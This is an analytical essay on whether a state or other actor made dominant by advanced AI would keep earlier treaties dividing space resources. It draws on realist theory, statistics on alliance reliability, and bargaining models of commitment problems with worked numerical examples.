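# Would an actor made dominant by AI keep earlier agreements about space? The realist case and its limits

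## What is the claim, and which agreements does it concern?

The realist case rests on an old idea from the study of international relations, that agreements between states last only while the powers behind them have reasons to keep them. If that is right, an actor that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) had made overwhelmingly powerful would keep only the promises about space that it wanted to keep.

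Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that divides the resources of the solar system equally. When they sign, their AI programmes are roughly level and neither can tell which will pull ahead. Ten years later one of them has, and its weapons and industry are so far beyond everyone else's that no combination of opponents could resist it. The treaty still assigns half of the asteroids and half of the sunlight to the weaker party, but nobody can make the stronger party hand them over.

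Both governments could have had excellent reasons to sign. Fin Moorhouse gives an example of such a deal in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle very fast AI progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) In the example, two powers each control 10 units of resources. Each would control 10,000 if it won outright and 1 if it lost, and each gives itself an even chance of winning. Each also values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth the same to each power as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), while an equal split would guarantee each 5,000.

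The deal becomes less attractive to a side as its chance of winning rises. Once it puts that chance above about 92%, it prefers the gamble to a half share. When the chance reaches 100%, honouring the treaty means giving up 5,000 units, and the realist asks what the other side could still offer or threaten to make up for that loss.

### The argument, premise by premise

Realism is a family of theories that say states act according to their power and interests because no authority stands above them, and that their agreements reflect both. The realist argument about AI and space is as follows.

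1. No authority stands above states that could make them keep their agreements.
2. States therefore keep agreements out of fear of what they would lose by breaking them, or hope of what they will gain by keeping them.
3. A decisive strategic advantage removes both the fear and the hope. Others can no longer punish the actor that holds it, and they have nothing to offer that it could not take.
4. Advanced AI could give one actor such an advantage.
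5. So, if that happened, only the winner's own values would decide which earlier agreements it kept.

Few critics of realism dispute the first premise as a description of the present. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) contrasts life inside a country, where a government enforces contracts and protects property, with relations between countries, where there is no such government. Distance would make this problem worse in space, because if an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years.

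Moorhouse judges that the usual penalties for breaking an agreement, sanctions and damage to reputation, are often too weak to hold a deal together when a party has much to gain by breaking it. States also keep their word out of habit, or because their officials think they ought to. The realist argument counts these motives among an actor's own values, so they remain in its conclusion as the only restraint left.

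The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as the "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes that definition and tightens it by requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require more than the power to destroy, since a state that could ruin its rivals but would be ruined in return does not dominate them.

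The dominant actor is the state, company, coalition, group or AI system that holds such an advantage. Under the tighter definition, the third premise is nearly true by definition, because an actor that others could still hurt would not count as dominant. The fourth premise then needs most of the factual support.

There is no clear historical example of such dominance. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter that Katja Grace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence 7*, one participant proposed the early American monopoly on the atomic bomb and the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others objected to both. The Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so a handful of bombs might not have defeated it. The Spanish were helped by epidemics and many local allies. The American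 case also shows how hard it is to infer a winner's values from its conduct. The United States did not attack, but that could have been because of scruple or because it doubted an attack would succeed.

The case for the fourth premise usually begins with an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain that better AI finds better algorithms, which yield better AI, and that this loop speeds up if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. They think such an accelerating loop is about as likely as not. Even without one, they think AI would more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years.

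In a period like that, even a short lead could give one actor far more power than its rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of a few months might be decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes a "strategic monopoly" that would leave rivals subject to one state's will, and distinguishes it from lesser superweapons that would bring sweeping advantages but leave nuclear deterrence in place. Only the monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that a short lead would be decisive: no single step in capability may be large enough, slow progress in robotics may hold back weapons manufacturing, and rivals may catch up by stealing the leader's models.

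The conclusion is conditional and does not predict that the winner would break its word. A dominant actor that valued its promises would keep them, and one that cared little for asteroids might keep them by default. The conclusion also assumes that the winner has a single will. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first AGI project could grow into a de facto world government. If a private company ran that project, the values that mattered could be those set by its governance rules or those of its chief executive alone, and the American or Chinese officials who signed the treaty might have no say.

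### What "voids" means, and which agreements are in question

A blunter version of the claim is that dominance voids earlier agreements in practice. A treaty remains legally binding even if one party grows dominant, and in the case of the United States and China, the winner would breach it on the day it took the loser's half. Other governments could protest with the law on their side. The realist claim is that their protest would change nothing unless the dominant actor cared about it. The winner might not even need to break the treaty openly if it could impose an interpretation that suited it.

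The main existing agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated with other states through the United Nations. More than 110 states, including China, are now parties. The treaty leaves space open for all states to explore and use, bars nuclear weapons from orbit, and forbids any state to make outer space or a celestial body its own, a rule known as the non-appropriation principle. It set up no court or police force. Lawyers still disagree about whether it allows a company to mine an asteroid and sell the metal.

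The claim also covers agreements that do not exist yet, above all a division of resources between great powers. Such an agreement would be far more specific than the 1967 treaty, and a winner would give up far more by honouring it. Less obviously, the claim covers contracts between private people. Moorhouse imagines two individuals who bet future wealth on whether governments will open space resources to private ownership by 2060, and notes that, unlike states, they can in principle turn to a court. But if the dominant actor controlled the courts or could ignore them, private claims to asteroids or starlight would depend on its goodwill as much as any treaty would.

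### Why space is the hard case

Almost all the energy and matter that a civilisation could use lies off the Earth. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 150 million kilometres. The Earth, with a radius of 6,371 kilometres, catches about half a billionth of it. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give two billionths, which is roughly four times too much.) Human energy production equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the Sun gives off some 20 trillion times as much energy as people now produce. The other planets together have more than 400 times the Earth's mass, and materials that are scarce on Earth are far more abundant in asteroids and on other bodies. Beyond the solar system, MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion galaxies that probes from Earth could possibly reach, each with around 100 billion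 stars.

These quantities would give a dominant actor an unusually strong reason to break a promise to share space. An equal division would require it to give up half of nearly everything it could ever own, far more than a strong state gives up under a fishing treaty. Its predecessors would have accepted those rules before anyone could exploit most of space. Access to space is also getting cheaper. *Space governance*, an introduction to the field from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the cost of launching a kilogram fell from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

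An actor could also become dominant by acquiring space resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw a comparison with Russia, which used better military technology to build an empire between the 1500s and 1900 and still owes much of its power to the land it took. A country or company that reached off-world resources first could likewise turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in wealth. It might dominate the others without using force or even making them poorer.

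### How the question arose

The doubt about space agreements developed among people who wanted to write such agreements. In 2022, several small groups formed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. One was the Center for Space Governance, whose founders credited Moorhouse with bringing together the movement's first community on space. Another was the Space Futures Initiative, which Ezell, Chang and Willner (2022) introduced in *Announcing the Space Futures Initiative* as an organization for research on long-term space governance.

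A commenter named Chris welcomed the Space Futures Initiative announcement but doubted that there was "any plausible model by which space governance becomes truly important before AGI arrives". Carson Ezell agreed that concrete regulations from before AGI would quite probably not matter very much, especially in the worst scenarios, but thought they might still shape society and the balance of power in the years before AGI. Ezell also expected the values of the leading actors in space to become very important, and some parts of the earlier framework to survive. Ezell added that rules for space might serve as a trial run for rules about AI.

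Much of this reply is compatible with the realist argument. Influence on the balance of power comes before anyone is dominant, and the realist argument itself concludes that the leading actors' values are important. The two could conflict over the expectation that parts of the framework would survive, but Ezell did not say what would make a dominant actor respect those parts. Chris's doubt applies well beyond space. If AGI will override whatever people agree about asteroids, it is hard to see why agreements about trade or borders would be more likely to last.

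In a March 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse listed the race for off-world resources among the "grand challenges" that an intelligence explosion would bring, alongside AI takeover and new weapons. They argued that some solutions, including agreements to share power, are feasible only if work on them starts before the explosion does. If international law clearly prohibited an exclusive grab for space resources, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. A realist can accept a treaty that works this way, because it relies on the fear of punishment while punishment is still possible. The treaty could not protect anyone once punishment was no longer possible.

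Jordan Stone, a visiting scholar who works on AI progress and space governance according to Forethought's *Jordan Stone*, has since listed the conditions under which space governance would matter much less:

- humanity goes extinct;
- AI takes over the world, or everyone follows the advice of a benevolent superintelligence;
- a person or small group takes over the world and does not care what others think.

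The realist argument concerns the takeovers on this list, whether by people or by AI. Stone allows an exception for a ruler who is open to advice, in which case a plan for space drawn up beforehand might have great influence. That exception again depends on the ruler's character. Stone also thinks the contest might not end on Earth, and guesses that events there will settle about 70% of the long-term future and competition within the solar system about 30%. These are one researcher's rough numbers, but if they are roughly right, there is a substantial share of futures in which several powers reach space and still have reasons to bargain with one another.

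By late 2026 the discussion had moved to particular countries and rockets. In an episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord* (2026), published on 10 November, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed whether SpaceX's Starship could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, whether the country could use that lead to shut rivals out of space, and how the prospect might affect a grand bargain with China. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to dominate space but to refrain from using it.

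## Why do realists think agreements last only as long as the balance of power behind them?

Realists agree that treaties depend on the balance of power, but they start from different assumptions about what states want. The differences matter here because an actor without rivals would no longer have some of the motives that realists use to explain why states break agreements.

### Fear between equals

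Realists often trace their tradition to Thucydides, an Athenian general who wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC. In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral, and demanded that it submit. In Thucydides' account the Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice, saying that it mattered only between equals in power and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians answered that Athens might one day be the weaker party and would then want others to believe in fair dealing. Athens besieged the town, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

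Another speech in the same history deals more directly with agreements, since Melos had no treaty for Athens to break. Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos, had joined Athens in an alliance against Persia, and over the following decades Athens turned most of its other allies into subjects. In 428 BC Mytilene revolted, and its envoys explained why to the Spartans. They argued that an alliance is safe only when each side fears the other equally, because a partner that wants to encroach then knows the odds are not in its favour. Mytilene, the weaker ally, broke the agreement because it expected Athens to break it later.

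Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides into English, gave this reasoning a general form in *Leviathan* (1651). "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", he wrote. He argued that whoever keeps their side of a contract first has no assurance that the other side will do the same, because a promise alone is too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Fear of a sovereign makes subjects keep their agreements, but sovereigns have no higher power to fear. Hobbes compared them to gladiators who keep their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another.

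Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. He thought this equality was why they would agree to set up a common ruler. In a later chapter, on the authority of God, he wrote that if any man had possessed irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone else at his own discretion. That is close to the modern claim about a dominant actor, but Hobbes also argued, against an imagined opponent called the Foole, that breaking covenants is usually imprudent.

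### Treaties as records of power

The British historian E. H. Carr applied the argument to treaties in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He thought the terms of any political treaty reflect the relative strength of the parties when they sign it. Strong states then insist that treaties are sacred, and weak states renounce the terms forced on them as soon as they feel able to. Germany, for example, accepted limits on its army at Versailles in 1919, after losing the First World War, and repudiated them in 1935 while rearming.

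Unlike Versailles, the imagined treaty between the United States and China would not have been dictated by one side. The country that became dominant could not complain that it had signed under duress, a common excuse for repudiation. But like Germany, it would have reason to want better terms because it would be much stronger than when it signed.

Hans Morgenthau, a lawyer who became one of the most influential realists in America, argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that states observe most rules of international law without being compelled to, because the rules suit all of them. Every government that sends ambassadors abroad benefits from diplomatic immunity, for example. But he thought the few rules that directly affect states' relative power need either shared interests or a balance of power to support them, and that where both are missing there is no international law at all.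 A treaty that split the solar system equally between two rivals would plainly belong to this group.

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They treated each state as a rational actor that pursues its interests in light of other states' interests and power, and they sorted the behaviour that people call compliance into four patterns:

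- coincidence of interest, where each state does what it would have done anyway;
- coordination, where each state wants to follow whatever standard the others follow;
- cooperation, where each state holds back because the other would retaliate later;
- coercion, where a strong state forces a weak one to comply.

An equal division of space would depend mainly on cooperation in this sense, and cooperation would fail once the weaker side could no longer retaliate. Coordination might survive, since even a dominant actor could want everyone to use the same traffic rules in orbit. But the dominant actor would choose those rules, and coercion would work only in its favour.

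Goldsmith and Posner also assumed that states have no preference for obeying international law as such. This makes their theory simpler, but it assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether a dominant actor would care about keeping its word. The theory therefore cannot settle whether such an actor would keep a promise it was free to break.

### When the rules fall behind

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) shifted attention from the character of states to the international system. Waltz calls this system anarchic because there is no government above states, so each state must look after its own security. When two states could both gain from a deal, each has to ask which will gain more, since the other may use a larger share to harm it. By this reasoning, states may refuse even a beneficial agreement, and will leave one that starts to favour a dangerous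 rival.

Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that the rules of an international system serve the states that were strongest when the rules were made. States then grow at different rates while the rules stay much the same, so the mismatch between rules and power tends to grow. A rising state will try to change the system once it expects to gain more than it loses, and it will keep expanding until further expansion would bring no net gain. In the past, a great war usually settled the conflict, and the winners wrote new rules.

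AI could open such a gap between power and rules in a few years instead of several decades. If the lead were decisive, the declining powers could not fight to defend the old rules, so there might be no great war. Gilpin also gives a reason for a strong state to stop expanding, which is that past empires found each new province cost more to hold. An actor with automated industry and no opponents might expand very far before reaching that point.

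*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) is the best-known modern statement of the realist view of agreements. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, defined institutions as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete. He argued that these rules reflect the distribution of power and the self-interest of the great powers, and have no independent effect on what states do. He derived this from anarchy and four further assumptions: every state has some means of attacking others, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about survival. He accepted that states often cooperate, but thought that competition for security limits how far they can go.

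If one state became dominant, at least one of these assumptions would fail, since other states could no longer do it serious harm. Its survival would be secure for the time being, so the desire to survive, which is central to Waltz's and Mearsheimer's theories, would give it little reason to seize an asteroid belt, except to stop a future rival from using it. Morgenthau thought states had a will to power beyond the need for safety, which would lead them to take more even when nobody threatened them. Mearsheimer noted this difference and placed himself closer to Waltz. Security-based realism therefore explains well why a dominant actor could break its promises, but less well why it would want to.

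Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, also challenged the claim about institutions, asking why states would keep expanding institutions that have no significance. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more hopeful theory. That answer is awkward for a realist, because if policymakers' beliefs can shape a great power's conduct for decades while it still has rivals, it is harder to hold that power and interest explain nearly everything.

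### Do treaties change what states do?

States comply with most of the treaties they sign. Some scholars concluded in the early 1990s that enforcement is rarely necessary, and that when states don't comply, it is mostly because the rules are unclear or the states lack the means to follow them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that the treaties require very little.

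One way to judge a treaty is by its depth, the difference between what states do under it and what they would have done without it. Suppose a country would catch 100 tonnes of cod without a treaty. It will almost certainly comply with a treaty that sets a limit of 99 tonnes, but that doesn't show it would comply with a limit of 50. Deeper treaties also make cheating more profitable, so they need heavier penalties to hold.

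The same objection applies to the Outer Space Treaty's record. No state has annexed any part of the Moon since 1967, but no state could have made much use of it. Governments have so far given up almost nothing by complying with the non-appropriation principle, so their good record is weak evidence of what they would do if complying meant giving up half the resources of the solar system.

Beth Simmons (2000) tested whether a legal promise changes behaviour, using the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions such as imports. Members can choose when to accept it, so Simmons could compare those that had accepted it with those that had not. The governments that had accepted it imposed fewer restrictions, even after she allowed for differences in their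 economies. She attributed this largely to their concern for their reputations.

Jana von Stein (2005) answered that the two groups had differed before anyone signed. The IMF encouraged countries to accept Article VIII once they had removed their restrictions and seemed able to manage without them. When she modelled the decision to sign together with later conduct, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. She concluded that the treaty mainly screens for states that would have complied anyway, and does much less to constrain them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by matching signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect.

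The dispute is about currency rules, where much less is at stake than in a division of space, but screening matters in both cases. An outsider can learn something from a signature if only states that mean to comply are willing to sign. A deal made before anyone knows who will win the AI race would not screen governments in this way, because both sides would want to sign it as insurance against losing, even a government that intended to break it if it won.

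### Alliances in wartime

Military alliances are a closer test of the realist claim. They can require a state to risk its soldiers' lives for another country, and a war shows fairly clearly whether it does. Researchers usually start with a list of wars, look up the alliances of each country involved, and check whether each treaty applied in those circumstances. They then record whether the ally kept its promise.

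The first results favoured the realists. Two early studies found that states honoured only 27% and 23% of their alliances in war, according to Storm (2023) in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, then examined what the treaties required. Many applied only to particular enemies or regions, and many did not oblige an ally to fight, so a state that stayed out of a war had often kept its promise. After accounting for these terms, they found alliances reliable 74.5% of the time.

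The finding that allies kept about three in four of their promises does not by itself refute realism, since an ally may fight because it still wants to. Comparing the promises states broke with those they kept is a better test. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) does this with detailed data on alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944. Leeds reasoned that alliances are burdensome to form, so leaders mostly enter those they expect to honour. Violations should then occur when circumstances have changed since the signing, or when a state suffers little for breaking its word.

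The data fitted both expectations. A change in a state's power since the alliance was formed strongly predicted that it would break its commitment, and so did a change in how it made policy. Major powers broke their promises more often than minor ones, and non-democracies more often than democracies. Leeds argued that states in both groups suffer less when they do so.

This is the most direct statistical support for the realist argument, but it has two gaps when applied to an actor made dominant by AI. First, the headline result does not separate rising states from declining ones. A declining state may abandon an ally because it can no longer help, which is different from a strong state deciding that it does not need to. Second, a change in power can strongly predict violations even if most states keep their promises after such a change. If the change doubled the risk of a broken promise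 from 20% to 40%, for instance, states would still keep 60% of their promises.

The finding about democracies is less secure. In later work, Nieman and Gibler attribute a state's reliability to its strategic situation and its opportunities to renege, not to its domestic institutions. Their work is summarised in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict. If they are right, there is less reason to expect a democratic winner of the AI race to keep its word simply because it is a democracy. Their emphasis on a state's circumstances over its form of government also fits the realist view better than Leeds's result does.

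Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) extended the record to 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*. Storm reports that they found states honoured their commitments in 50% of cases overall and in 41% of cases involving defence pacts, which promise help to an ally under attack. The reported percentages imply that states honoured defence pacts in about 36 of the 59 tests before 1945 (61%) and only 6 of the 43 from 1945 onwards (14%).

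Much of this collapse, which would suggest that alliances became nearly worthless after the Second World War, may come from the method. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann looked only at wars between states, and they counted a state as joining a war only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. By Storm's count, wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but just 19% of those active afterwards. An alliance that deters every attacker never enters the sample, although it may be the most reliable of all.

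The American cases illustrate the problem. On this coding, the United States did not honour a single alliance commitment between 1945 and 2003, based on five cases involving 5 of its 19 defence alliances. Two of the five come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries and could not have fought for one without breaking its promise to the other. Another is the 1958 crisis, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. The American navy escorted supply ships to the islands, but this did not count because American forces did not join the war. Most American defence treaties with a single partner require each party only to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution, so it is debatable whether the United States had promised to fight.

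The most recent estimate falls between the earlier ones. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, collected new data and tried several definitions. They estimate that over two centuries, states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war and violated the rest. They too find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but they attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

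Two-thirds is much higher than a crude realist would expect, but well below what a state would want if its whole future depended on the promise. The figure is an average over very different situations. The cases that matter most for a space treaty are those in which one partner had become much stronger and gained a great deal by defecting, and these are a small part of the record.

### From strong states to a dominant one

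None of the states in these studies held a decisive strategic advantage. Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 were stronger than their allies, but both faced rivals that could hurt them. When a strong state kept a promise, it may have valued its word or feared the consequences of breaking it, and the data don't show which. A dominant actor would have only the first motive. The two-thirds figure is far too optimistic for such an actor if past states kept their promises mainly out of fear, but it might hold up fairly well if they did so mainly out of habit and conviction.

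Alliance promises also differ from a promise to share space. A defence pact requires a state to go to war, which it may fail to do because it is too weak or its voters refuse. An agreement to leave half the asteroids alone requires only restraint, which is easier in one respect because it takes no army and no sacrifice of lives. But the temptation to break the agreement would not end with a single war, so the dominant actor would have to keep resisting it for as long as the agreement was meant to last.

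Waltz (2000) gives a more general reason for caution. In an essay on realism after the Cold War, he wrote that if the international system were transformed, "the past would no longer serve as a guide to the future". He argued that democracy, trade and institutions had not transformed it. World domination by one actor would transform it, because it would replace the anarchy that Waltz assumed with something closer to a government.

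The closest precedents are institutions in which one state was far stronger than the other members. Ruggie (1995), another of Mearsheimer's critics, pointed out that American policymakers after the Second World War wanted institutions as well as a favourable balance of power. They supported the United Nations, NATO and European unification, often against the objections of realists at home. This is evidence that a leading state may choose to work through rules. But the Soviet Union gave them a strong reason to keep their allies content. John Ikenberry has attributed American restraint after the Cold War, when the United States was dominant, to the institutions already in place, but Russia still had a large nuclear arsenal.

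In *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, Choi (2021) compared three institutions to find out which survive a large change in the balance of power. The Concert of Europe, an arrangement among the great powers after the defeat of Napoleon, worked fairly well for over three decades and broke down with the Crimean War. Choi attributed the breakdown to Britain's industrial rise and to the lack of a common interest between Russia and the Western powers. NATO and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, both remained effective after the Cold War.

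Mearsheimer predicted in 1994 that without the Soviet threat NATO would have to disappear or rebuild itself around the new distribution of power. NATO has since grown from 16 members to 32. A realist can call that rebuilding, but the prediction would have fit almost any outcome except an unchanged alliance.

Choi explains the pattern by how many great powers belong to an institution and whether its rules bind them. Great powers that have grown stronger demand new rules, and ignore the old ones if refused. The most durable institution therefore has one great power and rules that mainly restrict everyone else. The Concert had several great powers and tried to restrain them all. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restricts states without nuclear weapons. It also commits the five nuclear powers it recognises to pursue disarmament, but more than fifty years later all five still have their arsenals.

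Three cases cannot establish a general law, and Choi's standard for effectiveness is modest, requiring only that members cooperate in good faith on a problem and do not fight one another. Still, the argument supports a more precise forecast than the claim that dominance voids every agreement. A dominant actor would have good reason to uphold rules that stop other states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but much less reason to uphold an equal division of the solar system, which would restrict it more than anyone else.

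## Why can the future winner not bind itself in advance?

Both governments can foresee that the winner will have little reason to honour an equal division of the solar system, so they might try to bind themselves before either has won. Each would give up its freedom to break the treaty if the other did the same, but a government cannot give up that freedom just by saying so. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that is good for both sides fails because one side will later have both the reason and the power to break it.

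### A bargain that both sides want and cannot have

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division they expect a war to produce. Anarchy explains why nobody stops states from fighting, but not why they fail to reach such an agreement. Fearon's two main answers are that states hide and misrepresent their strength, and that they face a commitment problem, which can lead to war even when neither side hides anything.

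In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in every period, without end. Each period A demands a share, and B either accepts what remains or goes to war. A would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in any later one, and p₂ is higher because A is rising. The winner sets the division for good. War costs B an amount c_B, in the same units as the prize. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to a payoff one period later compared with the same payoff now. B attacks in the first period if

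δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the rise in A's chance of winning. The right side depends on how much fighting would hurt B, and it becomes very small when states care a lot about the future.

Suppose A and B start with equal chances of winning a war (p₁ = 0.5), A's chance then rises to 0.8, δ is 0.9, and war lowers each side's payoff by 1. The whole stream of prizes is worth 10 today. Splitting it equally forever would give each state 5, while fighting at once would give each an expected 4, so both prefer the split. From the second period on, however, A can demand 0.9 of each prize, because B would do no better by fighting. The most A can offer in return is the whole first prize. B would then get 1 now and 0.1 in each later period, worth 1.9 in total today, so it attacks in the first period for an expected payoff of 4.

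A also loses, ending up with 4 instead of 5, and would gladly have bound itself. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would like A to give a guarantee, but both know it would be worthless once A was dominant. This can happen even if neither state is greedy or suspicious. In Fearon's model, each understands the other's motives perfectly, and B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect A to invade.

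Fearon illustrates the argument with Russia before the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could in principle have promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Austria would have been readier to give way to a stronger Russia, so Russia would have pushed further, regardless of what its leaders had earlier intended. Fearon claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

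### How large and fast the shift must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a more general condition that covers Fearon's case and several others. Two actors, 1 and 2, again divide a prize worth 1 in each period. B is now the present value of all the prizes together, 1/(1 − δ). M₁(t) and M₂(t) are the amounts that actors 1 and 2 could each secure by force at time t, after allowing for what the fighting would destroy.

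Actor 1 is weak now but rising. To avoid a fight it must offer actor 2 at least M₂(t). It can hand over the whole of today's prize, worth 1. It can also promise something from later periods, but no more than B − M₁(t+1), because once it is stronger it will never settle for less than it could take by force. Discounted to the present, that promise is worth δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If the two amounts together fall short of M₂(t), actor 2 fights. Rearranging gives Powell's condition:

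δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much more the rising actor will be able to take by force one period later. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount left over after each actor has received what it could get by fighting. The bargain fails when the shift in power within a single period is larger than this surplus. If power shifts slowly, the declining actor loses little by waiting another period, and the rising actor can compensate it. If the shift is large and fast, most of the compensation would have to come later, when the rising actor will no longer want to provide it.

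For very patient states the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough to make the bargain fail. If war destroys a fifth, the increase must exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half, no increase is large enough.

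That reassuring last result depends on the simplified version's assumption that fighting is as destructive after the shift as before it. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could take everything with almost no destruction, so M₁(t+1) would equal B. Powell's full condition then reduces to M₂(t) > 1, so the other side fights if it can now secure more than one period's prize by force. In the numerical example above, it could secure 4.

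Nuclear weapons could prevent that war, but the treaty would still fail. If fighting now would leave both sides with almost nothing, M₂(t) would be below 1, and the side falling behind might prefer to submit. Whether it fought or submitted, it would not get the equal share that both governments wanted.

*Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's theory to a race for artificial superintelligence and argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of war before one state develops it. A treaty over space could therefore collapse even if the winner never broke it, because the side falling behind might attack while it still could.

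There is little historical evidence for shifts on this scale. *An Economic Theory of War* describes large and rapid economic shifts in power as "exceedingly rare" (Monteiro and Debs 2018). Fearon also doubts that the preventive motive alone explains a few older cases, including 1914. But if AI produced a century of technological progress in ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely, rapid shifts might become common.

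Resources in space raise a further difficulty, because whoever gets them also becomes stronger. Fearon discusses the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the new position to demand more. The Soviet Union then attacked.

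Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that limits this worry. If each small transfer changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides never fight, and the stronger one gains ground little by little. War requires a sudden shift in power. Handing over asteroids a few at a time might therefore keep the peace, unless a single step, such as building the first lunar factory that can copy itself, gave one side a sudden lead. But this peace would not protect the weaker side's share.

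### What an early deal would be worth

In Fearon's and Powell's models, both sides know which of them is rising. The American and Chinese governments in the imagined treaty don't know this, so each has a reason to insure itself against losing. The value of that insurance depends on the odds of winning, as Moorhouse shows with an example in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser is left with 1.

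Moorhouse measures the utility of r units as log₁₀(r), so 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and a single unit has a utility of 0. Without a deal, a power with probability p of winning therefore has an expected utility of 4p. Its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it would value equally, is 10^(4p) units.

By the same measure, the 5,000 units from an equal split are worth about 3.70. A power prefers the equal split if 4p is below 3.70, which means p is below 0.925. Its rival wins with probability 1 − p, so it prefers the split if p is above 0.075. Both therefore prefer an equal split at any odds between those limits, which Moorhouse gives as about 8% and 92%. Outside them, an unequal deal is still possible. A leader with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 91% of everything, and its rival would accept as little as 0.01%.

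The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received its certainty equivalent:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Gain to be shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

As the winner becomes clear, the smallest share the leader would accept rises towards the whole 10,000. The other side's minimum falls, but it was already so small that this leaves almost nothing extra for the leader. Most of the room for a deal disappears once the winner is almost certain. A power with an 80% chance of winning would still gain enormously from an equal split, while one with a 99% chance would refuse it.

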